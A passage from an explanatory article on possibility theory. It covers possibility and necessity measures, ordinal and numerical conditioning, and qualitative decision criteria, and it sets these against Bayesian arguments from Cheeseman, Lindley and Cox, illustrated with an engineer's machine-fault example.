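# Possibility theory: measuring uncertainty without a single probability

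## What possibility and necessity measure

Possibility theory is a branch of mathematics that deals with incomplete information. It assigns two numbers to an event, such as a power cut tomorrow, where probability theory assigns one. The event's possibility measures how well it fits what someone knows, and its necessity measures how certain that knowledge makes it. Both run from 0 to 1. For a person who knows next to nothing about power cuts, a cut tomorrow has possibility 1 and necessity 0, because they know nothing that counts against it or guarantees it.

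### From surprise to possibility

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle published the first graded theory of this kind in 1949. He was concerned with decisions that can be made only once. Derbyshire (2026) describes them as experiments that destroy and remake the range of things that can happen. Past frequencies are of little help with such decisions, so Shackle asked how surprised the decision maker would be if a given thing happened. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, restates the axioms in modern notation. Potential surprise runs from 0 to 1, and the surprise at "A or B" equals the smaller of the surprises at A and at B. If a flood would astonish a factory owner and a strike would only mildly surprise her, she would be only mildly surprised to learn that one or the other had closed the factory.

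Dubois and Prade recount in *Possibility Theory and Its Applications* that two philosophers reached similar structures while working on other problems. In 1973 David Lewis ranked possible worlds by their similarity to a given world to explain when a sentence like "If I were rich, I would buy a big boat" is true. L. J. Cohen was considering courts of law, where a charge and its denial cannot both be provable, even partly. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who worked independently and started from the meaning of ordinary words, introduced the name "theory of possibility" in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978).

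Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, computer scientists in Toulouse, then turned the idea into a general theory of incomplete knowledge. As they recall in *40 Years of Research in Possibilistic Logic*, their 1988 book used possibility and necessity as a pair. In Shackle's terms, possibility is 1 minus potential surprise, and the necessity of an event is the surprise one would feel if it did not happen.

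### Hans's breakfast

Zadeh explained the difference between possibility and probability using the example of Hans, who eats some number of eggs for breakfast. Each number has a possibility, which is how easily Hans can eat that many, and a probability, which is how likely he is to do so.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
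| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Eating three eggs has possibility 1 and probability 0.1. Eating four also has possibility 1, but its probability is 0. The probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one means lowering another. The possibilities can sum to more than 1, and here they sum to 6, because the ease of eating four eggs doesn't reduce the ease of eating three.

Zadeh connected the two rows only loosely. Making an event less possible tends to make it less probable, but an improbable event can remain perfectly possible. To measure how well the rows agree, he multiplied possibility by probability for each number of eggs and added the products. For Hans the sum is 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1, the highest value it can take, because all the probability lies on breakfasts that Hans can manage without effort.

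The example misleads because, as Dubois and Prade remark, Zadeh's grades here stand for ease. They share Shackle's notion of possibility, which is how plausible something is given what one knows. *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions* (Dubois and Prade, 2015) contrasts "it is possible to", the first sense, with "it is possible that", the second. A neighbour who has seen that Hans has only two eggs left would give three eggs the grade 0 in the second sense, although Hans could eat three as easily as ever. From here on, possibility means plausibility given what someone knows.

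### A vague word and an unknown age

Zadeh's language-based approach can cause another confusion. A fuzzy set is a set that things can belong to by degrees, and Zadeh treated "young" as one. His formula gives full membership up to age 20, half membership at 30 and none from 40. At 28, membership is 1 − 2 × (8/20)² = 0.68.

That figure, 0.7, can be used in two ways. If everyone knows that John is 28, then "John is young" is true to degree 0.7, and the only thing unclear is the meaning of "young". If a listener knows only that "John is young", then "John is 28" is either true or false, but the listener doesn't know which. Zadeh postulated that the possibility that John is 28 is then 0.7.

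Dubois and Prade (2013, written in the late 1980s) derive this step from a more general rule in *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*. One can get the grade of "Mary is young and her age is x" by combining either the grade of "young" given x with the grade of x, or the grade of x given "young" with the grade of "young". Someone with no prior idea of Mary's age gives possibility 1 both to every age and to her being young, so these factors have no effect and the two conditional grades are equal. The degree to which "young" is true of age x is therefore also the degree to which age x is possible once we know Mary is young. It is not a degree of certainty, because "young" fits a whole range of ages, so the necessity of any exact age is normally 0.

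Spohn calls it a serious confusion to treat uncertainty as a kind of vagueness. Whether Konstanz is a town or a city is unclear because the words are vague, and no further information about Konstanz would settle it, whereas information can remove uncertainty about a fact. The objection applies more to Zadeh's starting point than to the theory as Dubois and Prade developed it, since their grades need not come from words. Spohn concedes that they are less concerned with interpretation than with computation, but he adds that if "possibility" covers anything that obeys the formal rules, it is unclear what quantity one is supposed to measure.

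### The two measures

Take a machine whose alarm has gone off. Exactly one of three causes, s1, s2 or s3, is responsible. Each is a state, meaning one complete way the world might be, among alternatives that exclude each other. An engineer finds s1 entirely plausible, s2 less so, and s3 hardly plausible, and grades them:

π(s1) = 1, π(s2) = 0.6, π(s3) = 0.2.

The function π is a possibility distribution. A grade of 0 means a state is ruled out, and a grade of 1 means it is fully possible. Several states can have grade 1, and at least one must. One of the listed causes is the true one, so grading them all below 1 would partly reject the whole list.

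An event is a set of states. Its possibility Π is the highest grade among the states in which it occurs. Its necessity N is 1 minus the possibility that it does not occur:

Π(A) = max of π(s) over the states s in A

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

So Π(s2 or s3) = max(0.6, 0.2) = 0.6. The cause is not s1 exactly when it is s2 or s3, so N(s1) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The same two steps give every other value.

| Event | Π | N |
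|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| s2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| s3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| s1 or s2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| s1 or s3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| s2 or s3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| s1 or s2 or s3 | 1 | 1 |

The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the possibilities of A and B. This rule, called maxitivity, replaces the addition rule of probability theory. When the states form a continuum, such as all the lengths a crack might have, a probability is found by integrating over them and a possibility by taking the maximum. *Valid and efficient possibilistic structure learning in Gaussian linear regression* (2025) treats this as the key mathematical difference between the two theories.

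The matching rule for necessity is that N(A and B) is always the smaller of N(A) and N(B), so one is only as certain of both claims together as of the less certain one. N(A or B), however, can be greater than both N(A) and N(B). For example, the engineer is certain to degree 0.8 that the cause is s1 or s2, but only to degree 0.4 that it is s1 and to degree 0 that it is s2.

In every row of the table, and in general, necessity is above 0 only where possibility is 1. Either an event or its negation contains a state with grade 1, so at least one of the two has necessity 0, and nobody can be partly certain of both. As an event becomes more credible, its possibility therefore rises from 0 to 1 while its necessity stays at 0, and then its necessity starts to rise.

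### Ruling out nothing without a reason

Instead of picking the three grades directly, the engineer could have stated that she is certain at least to degree 0.4 that the cause is s1, and at least to degree 0.8 that it is s1 or s2. Many distributions satisfy both statements. Dubois and Prade choose among them by the principle of minimal specificity, which gives every state the highest grade that the information allows, so that nothing is ruled out without a reason.

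The first statement sets a ceiling of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on every state other than s1, which gives the grades 1, 0.6 and 0.6. The second sets a ceiling of 0.2 on s3 alone, which gives 1, 1 and 0.2. Both ceilings apply, so each state takes the lower one, which gives 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the distribution above. A grade of 0.3 for s2 would also satisfy both statements, but the engineer has given no reason for that extra doubt. When the evidence is statistical data rather than statements of knowledge, Dubois and Prade recommend the opposite policy of taking the narrowest distribution that covers the observations. This assumes that what nobody has observed does not happen.

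Someone with no information at all gives every state the grade 1. Any event that is neither impossible nor sure contains at least one state, so its possibility Π is 1. Its negation also contains at least one state and has possibility 1, so the event's necessity N is 1 − 1 = 0. Dividing a state into finer ones doesn't change these values. If the engineer learns that s3 covers two different faults, each fault also gets possibility 1 and necessity 0. Whether probability can express ignorance equally well is disputed.

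### Why "and" does not take the minimum

The possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities, but the possibility of "A and B" can be less than the smaller one. For example, let A be "s1 or s3" and B be "s2 or s3". Then Π(A) = 1 and Π(B) = 0.6, but A and B occur together only in s3, so Π(A and B) = 0.2.

This is because each event's possibility comes from its best state, and the best states may differ. A gets its 1 from s1 and B gets its 0.6 from s2, but neither state belongs to both events. Maxitivity avoids this problem because the best state of "A or B" is always the best state of one of them. For "and", the general rule is only that Π(A and B) is at most the smaller possibility. Zadeh's 1978 paper already contained this inequality, with equality for events that do not interact, which are roughly the counterpart of independent events in probability.

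Critics nevertheless attributed the stronger rule to the theory. Dubois and Prade replied to one of them, Cheeseman, a defender of probability in artificial intelligence, that the two rules together exclude all uncertainty. "A and not A" is impossible, so under the stronger rule the smaller of Π(A) and Π(not A) would be 0. "A or not A" is certain, so the larger is 1. Every event would then be either certainly true or certainly false.

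Degrees of truth do not have this restriction. If Mary is young to degree 0.7 and tall to degree 0.4, a fuzzy logician can compute the truth of "Mary is young and tall" from those two numbers alone. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, show that degrees of uncertainty about ordinary true-or-false statements cannot be computed this way for "and", "or" and "not" all at once. *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* traces the long controversy over these theories to the confusion of belief with truth.

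### Two ways to update

Suppose the engineer inspects the machine and rules out s1. The two remaining causes have grades 0.6 and 0.2. One of them must now rise to 1, and what happens to the other depends on what the grades mean.

In the ordinal setting, only the order of the possibility grades matters. The grades 1, 0.6 and 0.2 carry the same information as 1, 0.9 and 0.1, or as the labels "normal", "odd" and "very odd". In the numerical setting, their sizes matter too, so the fact that 0.6 is three times 0.2 is meaningful. Dubois and Prade list five kinds of scale. The poorest is a bare ranking of the states, which cannot mark a state as impossible, and the richest is the interval from 0 to 1 with multiplication.

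Both settings start from one equation:

Π(A and B) = Π(B given A) ⋆ Π(A)

In the numerical setting, ⋆ is multiplication, so we condition by dividing, much as in probability. The evidence A is "s2 or s3", which has possibility 0.6. The grade of s2 becomes 0.6/0.6 = 1, and the grade of s3 becomes 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

In the ordinal setting, ⋆ is the minimum because ranks cannot be multiplied. For s3 the equation is 0.2 = min(x, 0.6), and its only solution is 0.2. For s2 it is 0.6 = min(x, 0.6), which holds for every x from 0.6 to 1. Minimal specificity selects the highest solution, 1.

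| | π(s1) | π(s2) | π(s3) | N(s2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the inspection | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After, ordinal rule | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| After, numerical rule | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both rules now make s2 the leading suspect, but they differ in how certain the engineer should be of it. The numerical rule preserves the ratio of three to one between s2 and s3, while the ordinal rule preserves only their order. Under the ordinal rule, any evidence that raises the possibility of an event raises it to 1, so evidence can never make a doubtful event gradually more possible. Dubois and Prade acknowledge this as a limit on what the rule can express.

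Spohn connects the choice of rules to his earlier complaint. He argues that without an account of what possibility measures, nothing clearly guides the definition of conditional possibility. Dubois and Prade choose the rule according to the scale. On a continuous numerical scale, the ordinal rule, which uses the minimum, can turn a small difference in grades into a large one. Had the engineer graded s3 at 0.59 instead of 0.2, the ordinal rule would have left it at 0.59 after the inspection, but a grade of 0.6 would have jumped to 1. Division would have given 0.98 and 1. The scale therefore determines the rule, but Spohn's question then becomes what justifies using a numerical scale. Anyone who divides 0.2 by 0.6 must be able to say what s2 had three times as much of, and one candidate is an upper limit on its probability.

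## The case for choosing by possibility alone

With colleagues in Toulouse, Dubois and Prade built a theory of choice for people who can only rank how plausible causes are and how good outcomes are. The theory uses no probabilities or averages. If Dubois and Prade are right, people can reach a decision without dividing one grade by another.

### Why not take an average

The standard rule of decision theory is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability, adding the products for each act and choosing the act with the highest total. The result depends on the sizes of the utilities, which a ranking of the outcomes alone does not provide.

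*Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (Fargier and Perny, 2013) gives an example with two equally plausible states and four outcomes. A bold act yields the best outcome in one state and the worst in the other, while a safe act yields the two middle outcomes. If the utilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the bold act has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5. If they are 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the safe act has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.4. Both sets of numbers rank the outcomes the same way, so choosing by average depends on information the person never gave. Comparing the worst outcomes avoids this, because the safe act's worst outcome is better under any numbers that preserve the ranking.

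Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013, first presented in 1998), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, add that averaging treats a decision as if it were repeated, so that good results could make up for bad ones. Their theory, like Shackle's, is meant for decisions made once. This argument is weaker than the one from rankings, because the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility in 1954 from axioms about preferences between acts, without relying on repetition.

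### Two rules for ranking acts

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example can do one of three things about the alarm. Repair A is perfect if the cause is s1, poor if it is s2, and wrecks the machine if it is s3. Option B is to shut the machine down and call a specialist, which is tolerable whatever the cause. Repair C works well for s1 and s2 but also wrecks the machine if the cause is s3. She grades the outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and u(s) is the utility of an act's outcome in state s. The two criteria are:

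pessimistic score = min over s of max(1 − π(s), u(s))

optimistic score = max over s of min(π(s), u(s))

In the pessimistic criterion, each state contributes the larger of two numbers, the utility of the outcome and the implausibility of the state. A state therefore lowers the score only if it is plausible and its outcome is bad. In the optimistic criterion, a state raises the score only if it is plausible and its outcome is good. Dubois and Prade credit the pessimistic criterion to Whalen and the optimistic one to Yager.

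With π = (1, 0.6, 0.2), the scores are:

| Act | u(s1) | u(s2) | u(s3) | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

An optimistic engineer chooses A because it perfectly fixes the most plausible cause. A pessimistic engineer chooses C, although it wrecks the machine if the cause is s3. She grades s3 as barely possible, so it contributes max(0.8, 0) = 0.8 to the calculation of C's score. It would contribute the same 0.8 if C worked well there too, so the disaster doesn't lower C's score. If she raised the grade of s3 to 0.4, C's score would fall to 0.6 and tie with B's, and at any higher grade she would choose B.

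If she knew nothing about the cause, all three grades would be 1. Then 1 − π(s) would be 0 everywhere, and the pessimistic score would be the act's worst utility: 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. This is the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is best, here B. *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory* (Dubois and Prade, 1995) presents its criterion as a generalisation of Wald's rule for people who are only partly ignorant.

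### One scale for plausibility and utility

Taking the larger of 1 − π(s) and u(s) makes sense only if plausibility and utility share one scale, which, as Fargier and Perny point out, two separate rankings don't provide. If the engineer keeps her ranking of the outcomes but changes the utilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85, B scores 0.9 while A and C score 0.8, so B replaces C as the pessimistic choice. The choice changes because all three utilities now exceed 0.8, the implausibility of s3.

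Dubois and colleagues call the common scale a strong assumption, and note that classical utility theory makes it too. They justify it by comparing bets with sure outcomes. A bet that yields the best outcome if the cause is s1, and the worst otherwise, has a pessimistic score equal to N(s1), which is 0.4. An outcome has utility 0.4 for the pessimistic engineer if she is indifferent between it and that bet. She still only has to rank her options, but the ranking must include both outcomes and bets.

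Fargier and Perny study rules that do without the common scale and compare two acts state by state. In one version, a person prefers A to C if she is more certain that A does at least as well as C than that C does at least as well as A. For the engineer these certainties are 0.4 and 0, so she prefers A. She also prefers A to B, again because A is best in the most plausible state, and how badly it does elsewhere doesn't count. If she knows nothing about the cause, all the certainties are 0 and she cannot choose among the three. *Qualitative decision theory* reports that such rules in general share these two defects, being sometimes overconfident and sometimes indecisive. Benferhat, Dubois and colleagues, in *Decision, Non-monotonicreasoning, possibilistic logic*, judge the approach ineffective for practical decisions.

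These rules do supply one argument for possibility over probability. Take three equally probable states and three acts with the outcomes (best, middle, worst), (middle, worst, best) and (worst, best, middle). If one prefers the act that is more likely to do better, the first act beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in two of the three states. The preferences form a circle, as majority votes can. Fargier and Perny find that strict preferences never do this when necessity replaces probability in the rule.

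### A theorem in Savage's style

Savage set out conditions on a person's preferences under which she behaves as if she had probabilities and maximised expected utility. Dubois and colleagues do the same for possibility, with finitely many states and outcomes. They keep Savage's axioms that the person can rank all acts consistently and that she is not indifferent between all outcomes. They weaken a third axiom, requiring only that replacing an outcome with a better one on some event never makes an act worse. Savage's version requires the replacement to make the act strictly better, unless the person treats the event as impossible. Dubois and colleagues also drop the axiom that needs infinitely many states.

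They also drop the sure-thing principle, under which the preference between two acts does not depend on their results in states where both acts have the same result. Their general framework allows any measure of confidence that never falls when an event grows to include more states, and some of these measures conflict with the principle. Suppose one of Ben, Carl, Dora and Eve is a thief. One witness says it was Carl or Dora, another says it was Ben or Eve, and neither can say more.

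A witness then supports a bet on "Carl or Dora" but none supports a bet on "Ben or Dora", so a person may prefer the first. Both bets win on Dora and lose on Eve. If both instead lose on Dora and win on Eve, the choice is between "Carl or Eve" and "Ben or Eve", and a witness supports only the second. The preference then reverses, although only the shared results have changed.

Dubois and colleagues replace the sure-thing principle with two conditions. Under *restricted conjunctive dominance*, someone who prefers act g to act f, and also prefers a sure outcome y to f, must still prefer g to f after every outcome of g better than y is reduced to y. Under *restricted disjunctive dominance*, someone who prefers f to both g and y must still prefer f to g after every outcome of g worse than y is raised to y.

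Expected utility violates the conjunctive condition. Let an event have probability 0.93, and compare these payoffs:

| Act | If the event occurs | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1000 | 2 | 930.14 |
| f | 3 | 100 | 9.79 |
| Sure outcome y | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| g reduced to at most 10 | 10 | 2 | 9.44 |

Both g and y beat f, but the reduced g loses to it. For someone who averages, the payoff of 1000 made up for the payoff of 2, but the reduced payoff does not. Dubois and colleagues illustrate the other attitude with a lottery whose prize changes from a seaside trip to a less attractive mountain trip. Someone who follows their conditions doesn't mind the change if she never thought winning plausible; otherwise, she values the new ticket exactly as much as the mountain trip. Someone who averages values the new ticket less than both the old ticket and the mountain trip.

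By the theorem, anyone who satisfies all these conditions ranks acts by a Sugeno integral. An act's integral is the highest level α such that she is confident, at least to degree α, of getting an outcome with utility at least α. Repair C yields at least 0.8 if the cause is s1 or s2, and the engineer is certain to degree 0.8 that it is one of these, so C scores 0.8. For an act with two possible outcomes, the integral is the median of the two utilities and her confidence in getting the better outcome. Suppose a driver gives utility 0.8 to a short delay and 0.2 to a long one. If her confidence in a short delay is 0.9, the route scores 0.8; if it is 0.5, the route scores 0.5; and if it is 0.1, the route scores 0.2.

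Dubois and colleagues single out the pessimistic criterion by extending the conjunctive condition to all acts. Consider the act that yields, in each state, the worse of the results of g and h. Under the extended condition, a person who prefers both g and h to f must also prefer this act to f. Her measure of confidence is then a necessity measure. Extending the disjunctive condition in the same way gives a possibility measure and the optimistic criterion.

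These demands are severe. Suppose bet g pays $100 if a coin lands heads, bet h pays $100 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. Someone who prefers each bet to a sure $20 violates the full conjunctive condition, because the worse of the two results is always nothing. Someone who prefers a sure $80 to each bet violates the full disjunctive condition, because the better result is always $100. Someone with both of these ordinary preferences fits neither criterion, but can still fit the general Sugeno form.

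Dubois and Prade accept that the conditions contradict expected utility. They consider the conditions reasonable for one-off decisions on a finite scale whose levels are so far apart that when someone prefers one act to another, the worse act's value is negligible by comparison. This assumption fits a choice between a working machine and a wrecked one better than a choice between modest sums of money.

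Even within these limits, the theorem partly answers Spohn's complaint that it is unclear what a grade of possibility measures, because a person's grades can be inferred from the bets she would accept. *Decision-theoretic foundations of qualitative possibility theory* therefore presents the approach as an "operationally testable description of possibility theory".

### Ties, and the way back to expected utility

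Another repair, D, has utilities (0.8, 1, 1). It is never worse than C, and it is better if the cause is s2 or s3. Yet D scores 0.8 on both criteria, as C does. Under the pessimistic criterion, the outcome in s1 limits D's score to 0.8, however good the outcomes in s2 and s3 are. *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fargier and Sabbadin, 2003) describes this as a failure of efficiency, the principle that an act should be preferred to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.

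The tie also violates the sure-thing principle. C and D share the outcome 0.8 in s1. If that shared outcome improves to 1, D rises to 1 while C stays at 0.8, and the engineer now prefers D. Under the two possibilistic criteria, however, changing a shared outcome can only create or remove ties, never reverse a strict preference as happened in the example of the four suspects.

Lexicographic refinements break such ties. The simplest kind compares the lowest contributions of the two acts and, if they are equal, moves on to the next lowest. The three states contribute 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 for C and 0.8, 1 and 1 for D, so D wins at the second comparison. Fargier and Sabbadin refine both the minimum and the maximum in a similar way and show that the resulting rules are special kinds of expected utility.

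The probabilities are "big-stepped", meaning each state is more probable than all the less probable states together. The utilities must also be far apart. For the engineer, one suitable choice gives s1, s2 and s3 probabilities in the ratio 10,000 to 3,000 to 1, and gives the outcomes graded 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 losses of 0, 1, 200, 3,000 and 10,000 respectively.

| Act | Pessimistic score | Expected loss |
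|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 693 |
| B | 0.6 | 200 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The expected losses preserve every strict preference of the pessimistic criterion and also distinguish D from C. Other numbers would also work if the steps were steep enough. The grade of 0.2 for s3 corresponds here to a probability of about 1 in 13,000. An engineer who meant only that s3 was unlikely, say 1 in 50, might not want to accept repair C on that basis.

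Fargier and Sabbadin argue that the refined rules remain qualitative, since one can apply them by comparing grades, without calculating a probability. The rules keep the practical advantage of not requiring numbers, but their claim to be an alternative to expected utility is weaker, because a person who uses them to avoid acts like C chooses exactly as some expected-utility maximiser would. In *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues find that the earlier refinements do not remove the difficulty for sequences of decisions. Their extension to such sequences also rests on expected utility.

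### Must one be an optimist or a pessimist?

In *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory* (2013, first presented in 2001), Giang and Shenoy object to having two criteria. In expected utility theory, a cautious person and a daring one have different utility functions but follow the same rule. In possibility theory they need different rules, and it is unclear which rule someone should follow if she cannot say whether she is cautious or daring.

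They also find that each rule can lead to bad choices. Suppose the best and the worst prize in a lottery are both fully possible. A pessimist is indifferent between this lottery and the worst prize for certain, even though the lottery could yield the best prize. An optimist is indifferent between the lottery and the best prize for certain, even though the lottery could yield the worst. One repair is to use the pessimistic criterion first and the optimistic one to break ties. The lottery then beats the certain worst prize, but C and D remain tied because they have the same score on both criteria.

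Giang and Shenoy instead give each outcome a pair of grades ⟨λ, μ⟩, at least one of which is 1. The person values the outcome as much as a lottery in which the best prize has possibility λ and the worst has possibility μ. The scale runs from ⟨1, 0⟩ (the best prize for certain) through ⟨1, 1⟩ to ⟨0, 1⟩ (the worst for certain). They evaluate an act by applying the optimistic formula to λ and to μ separately. The pessimistic criterion is the special case in which every outcome has λ = 1, and the optimistic criterion is the one in which every outcome has μ = 1.

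Suppose the engineer places the outcomes graded 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at ⟨1, 0.4⟩, ⟨1, 0.8⟩ and ⟨0.8, 1⟩. Repair A then comes to ⟨1, 0.6⟩ and B to ⟨1, 0.8⟩, so A now ranks above B. The unified criterion removes the need to choose between optimism and pessimism, but C and D are still tied, both at ⟨1, 0.4⟩.

Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, derives the unified criterion from axioms that would lead to expected utility if the lotteries were probabilistic. On this account, the two theories share their principles of rational choice and differ in how they represent uncertainty. Weng also finds the criterion too coarse and redefines the lotteries to obtain one that distinguishes between more acts.

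### Tests on people

Dubois and Prade argue that one can test the axioms by watching how people choose, but the best-known experiments concern people's judgments of uncertainty. Many studies had found that these judgments fit probability theory poorly. In *Testing the descriptive validity of possibility theory in human judgments of uncertainty* (2003), Raufaste, da Silva Neves and Mariné ran four experiments to see whether possibility theory fits better. The first two examined basic possibilistic measures. The other two used a new measuring instrument, the Ψ-scale, to compare how the two theories combine uncertain events with "and" and "or". They concluded that people's judgments are essentially qualitative and closer to possibility theory than to probability theory.

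That supports maxitivity as a description of how people judge, but someone could judge this way and still not choose by either criterion. *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features* (Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon, 2008) is closer to choice and concerns options with known advantages and drawbacks. It starts from extensions of maximin and its optimistic counterpart, maximax, which also leave many options tied. Under its most refined rule, the chooser cancels pros against cons of equal strength, starting with the most important. "Take the Best", a shortcut known to psychologists, is a special case of this rule, which is itself a special case of cumulative prospect theory, a numerical model of how people choose.

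Dubois and Prade report that criteria of this kind have been tested empirically. These tests are only indirectly relevant to the engineer's problem, because an option's pros and cons are all present at once, whereas only one of the three causes is real. The two coin bets would test the criteria more directly, since the pessimistic criterion rules out preferring both bets to $20 and the optimistic criterion rules out preferring $80 to both bets.

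## The Bayesian case that probability is enough

Refining the possibilistic criteria to break ties led back to expected utility. Bayesians would expect this, because they hold that all sound reasoning about uncertainty follows the rules of probability. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) called the rival theories "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), the statistician Dennis Lindley challenged the alternatives with the claim that probability can do better whatever they can do.

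### Probability as a degree of belief

Cheeseman attributes the rival theories to a narrow definition of probability as the share of past trials in which an event occurred. Under that definition, an event that occurred in its only trial has probability 1, and an event with no trials has no probability. He instead defines probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes a proposition, given particular evidence. Two engineers with different evidence can give s1 different probabilities without either making a mistake, though ideal reasoners with the same evidence would agree. Because this definition doesn't depend on past trials, the one-off decisions that concerned Shackle present no special difficulty.

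Cheeseman accepts that a ranking is enough for someone who only has to pick the most likely alternative. But a ranking does not show how likely that alternative is. If a machine has forty possible causes of failure, the leading one may have a probability of only 0.05, which is a reason to run more tests before repairing anything. In possibility theory, the leading cause has grade 1 however many rivals it has. Its necessity provides some of the missing information, since N(s1) = 0.4 for the leading cause s1 means that every rival is somewhat implausible. But necessity depends only on the strongest rival, not on the number of rivals.

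### Betting on both sides

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if A is true, and a person with no information about A treats its possibility as a fair price, at which she would either buy or sell. Both A and not-A have possibility 1, so she would pay 2 for a ticket on each. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 1 whatever happens. If she used necessity as the price instead, which is 0 for both A and not-A, she would sell both tickets for 0 and then have to pay 1.

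The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti turned this kind of example into a general argument. *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* (Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers, 1991) recounts his chief result, that only additive probabilities are coherent. Any other set of fair prices exposes a person to a guaranteed loss.

The argument depends on treating each grade as a price for both buying and selling, which Dubois and Prade do not propose. On their account, possibility 1 for both A and not-A means that no evidence counts against either, which is no reason to pay 1 for a ticket. One can also connect the grades to prices for only buying or only selling. The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes another response, in which a person uses a special kind of integral to compute her prices from non-additive degrees of belief. If the degrees satisfy certain axioms,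 she avoids every such guaranteed loss.

So the argument succeeds against anyone who states one fair price for every ticket, but it doesn't show that a person who knows nothing about A must have such a price.

### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox tried to derive probability without mentioning bets or frequencies. Cheeseman lists his requirements roughly as follows:

- A real number represents how plausible a statement is.
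- The ends of the scale agree with logic.
- If new evidence makes A slightly more plausible, it makes not-A slightly less plausible.
- The order in which one evaluates the evidence makes no difference.
- One uses all the available evidence where possible.
- Equivalent problems receive equal plausibilities.

The ordinary rules of probability follow, apart from a possible change of scale. Lindley (1990) relied on similar derivations by Ramsey, Savage, de Finetti and others when he wrote that the rules of combination "cannot be left to whim or fancy".

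Possibility theory violates the third requirement. Someone who starts with no information gives both A and not-A possibility 1. Evidence against A may lower its possibility to 0.6, but not-A stays at 1. Cox's formal version requires the number for A to fix the number for not-A. The engineer's grades violate this too, because "s1" and "s1 or s2" both have possibility 1, but their negations have possibilities 0.6 and 0.2.

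Dubois and Prade reply that this requirement rules out any distinction between possibility and certainty, which their theory is meant to draw. They also object to Cox's assumption that the rule for combining plausibilities is smooth. The minimum, which ordinal updating uses, satisfies his basic equation for "A and B" but is not smooth. Cox's result needs a rule whose output rises whenever either input rises, but the minimum of 0.2 and 0.9 stays at 0.2 when 0.9 becomes 1.

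Cheeseman argues that a claim doesn't need separate numbers for and against it. The designers of a medical expert system had asked a doctor about three observations that suggested a *Streptococcus* infection. The doctor accepted a probability of 0.7 for the infection but was uneasy about the 0.3 against it, since none of the observations counted against it. Cheeseman points out that the infection might have had a probability of 0.01 beforehand. In that case, the evidence raised it to 0.7 and lowered the probability of no infection from 0.99 to 0.3, so the 0.3 is what remains of the earlier doubt.

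This explains the doctor's unease without a second number, but only if the doctor had a prior probability, meaning one held before seeing the evidence. Dubois and Prade's objection still applies when someone has no information to base a prior on.

Cheeseman also argued that possibility theory assumes events depend on each other as much as they can. He was wrong, because his argument relies on a rule that is not part of the theory, that the possibility of "A and B" is always the minimum of the possibilities of A and B.

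### Penalties for inaccuracy

Lindley's best-known argument, from 1982, replaces bets with penalties for being wrong. Suppose the engineer gives a number x to each of the statements "the cause is s1", "the cause is s2" and "the cause is s3". Her penalty for each is (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false. Compare her possibility grades with one set of probabilities:

| True cause | Total penalty for 1, 0.6, 0.2 | Total penalty for 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
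|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| s2 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| s3 | 2.00 | 1.34 |

The probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 do better than both her possibilities and her necessity grades (0.4, 0 and 0), whatever the cause turns out to be.

Lindley allowed penalties other than squared error. *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability* (Molinari, 2023) lists his assumptions. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate statements, and each penalty changes smoothly with the number given. Only one number is rational for a statement that must be true, and only one, lower number is rational for a statement that must be false. A person's numbers are irrational if another set of numbers would never give a higher total penalty and would sometimes give a lower one.

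Write f(x, 1) for the penalty if the statement is true and f(x, 0) for the penalty if it is false, and f′ for their rates of change with x. Lindley proved that rational numbers become probabilities under the conversion

P(x) = f′(x, 0) / (f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1)).

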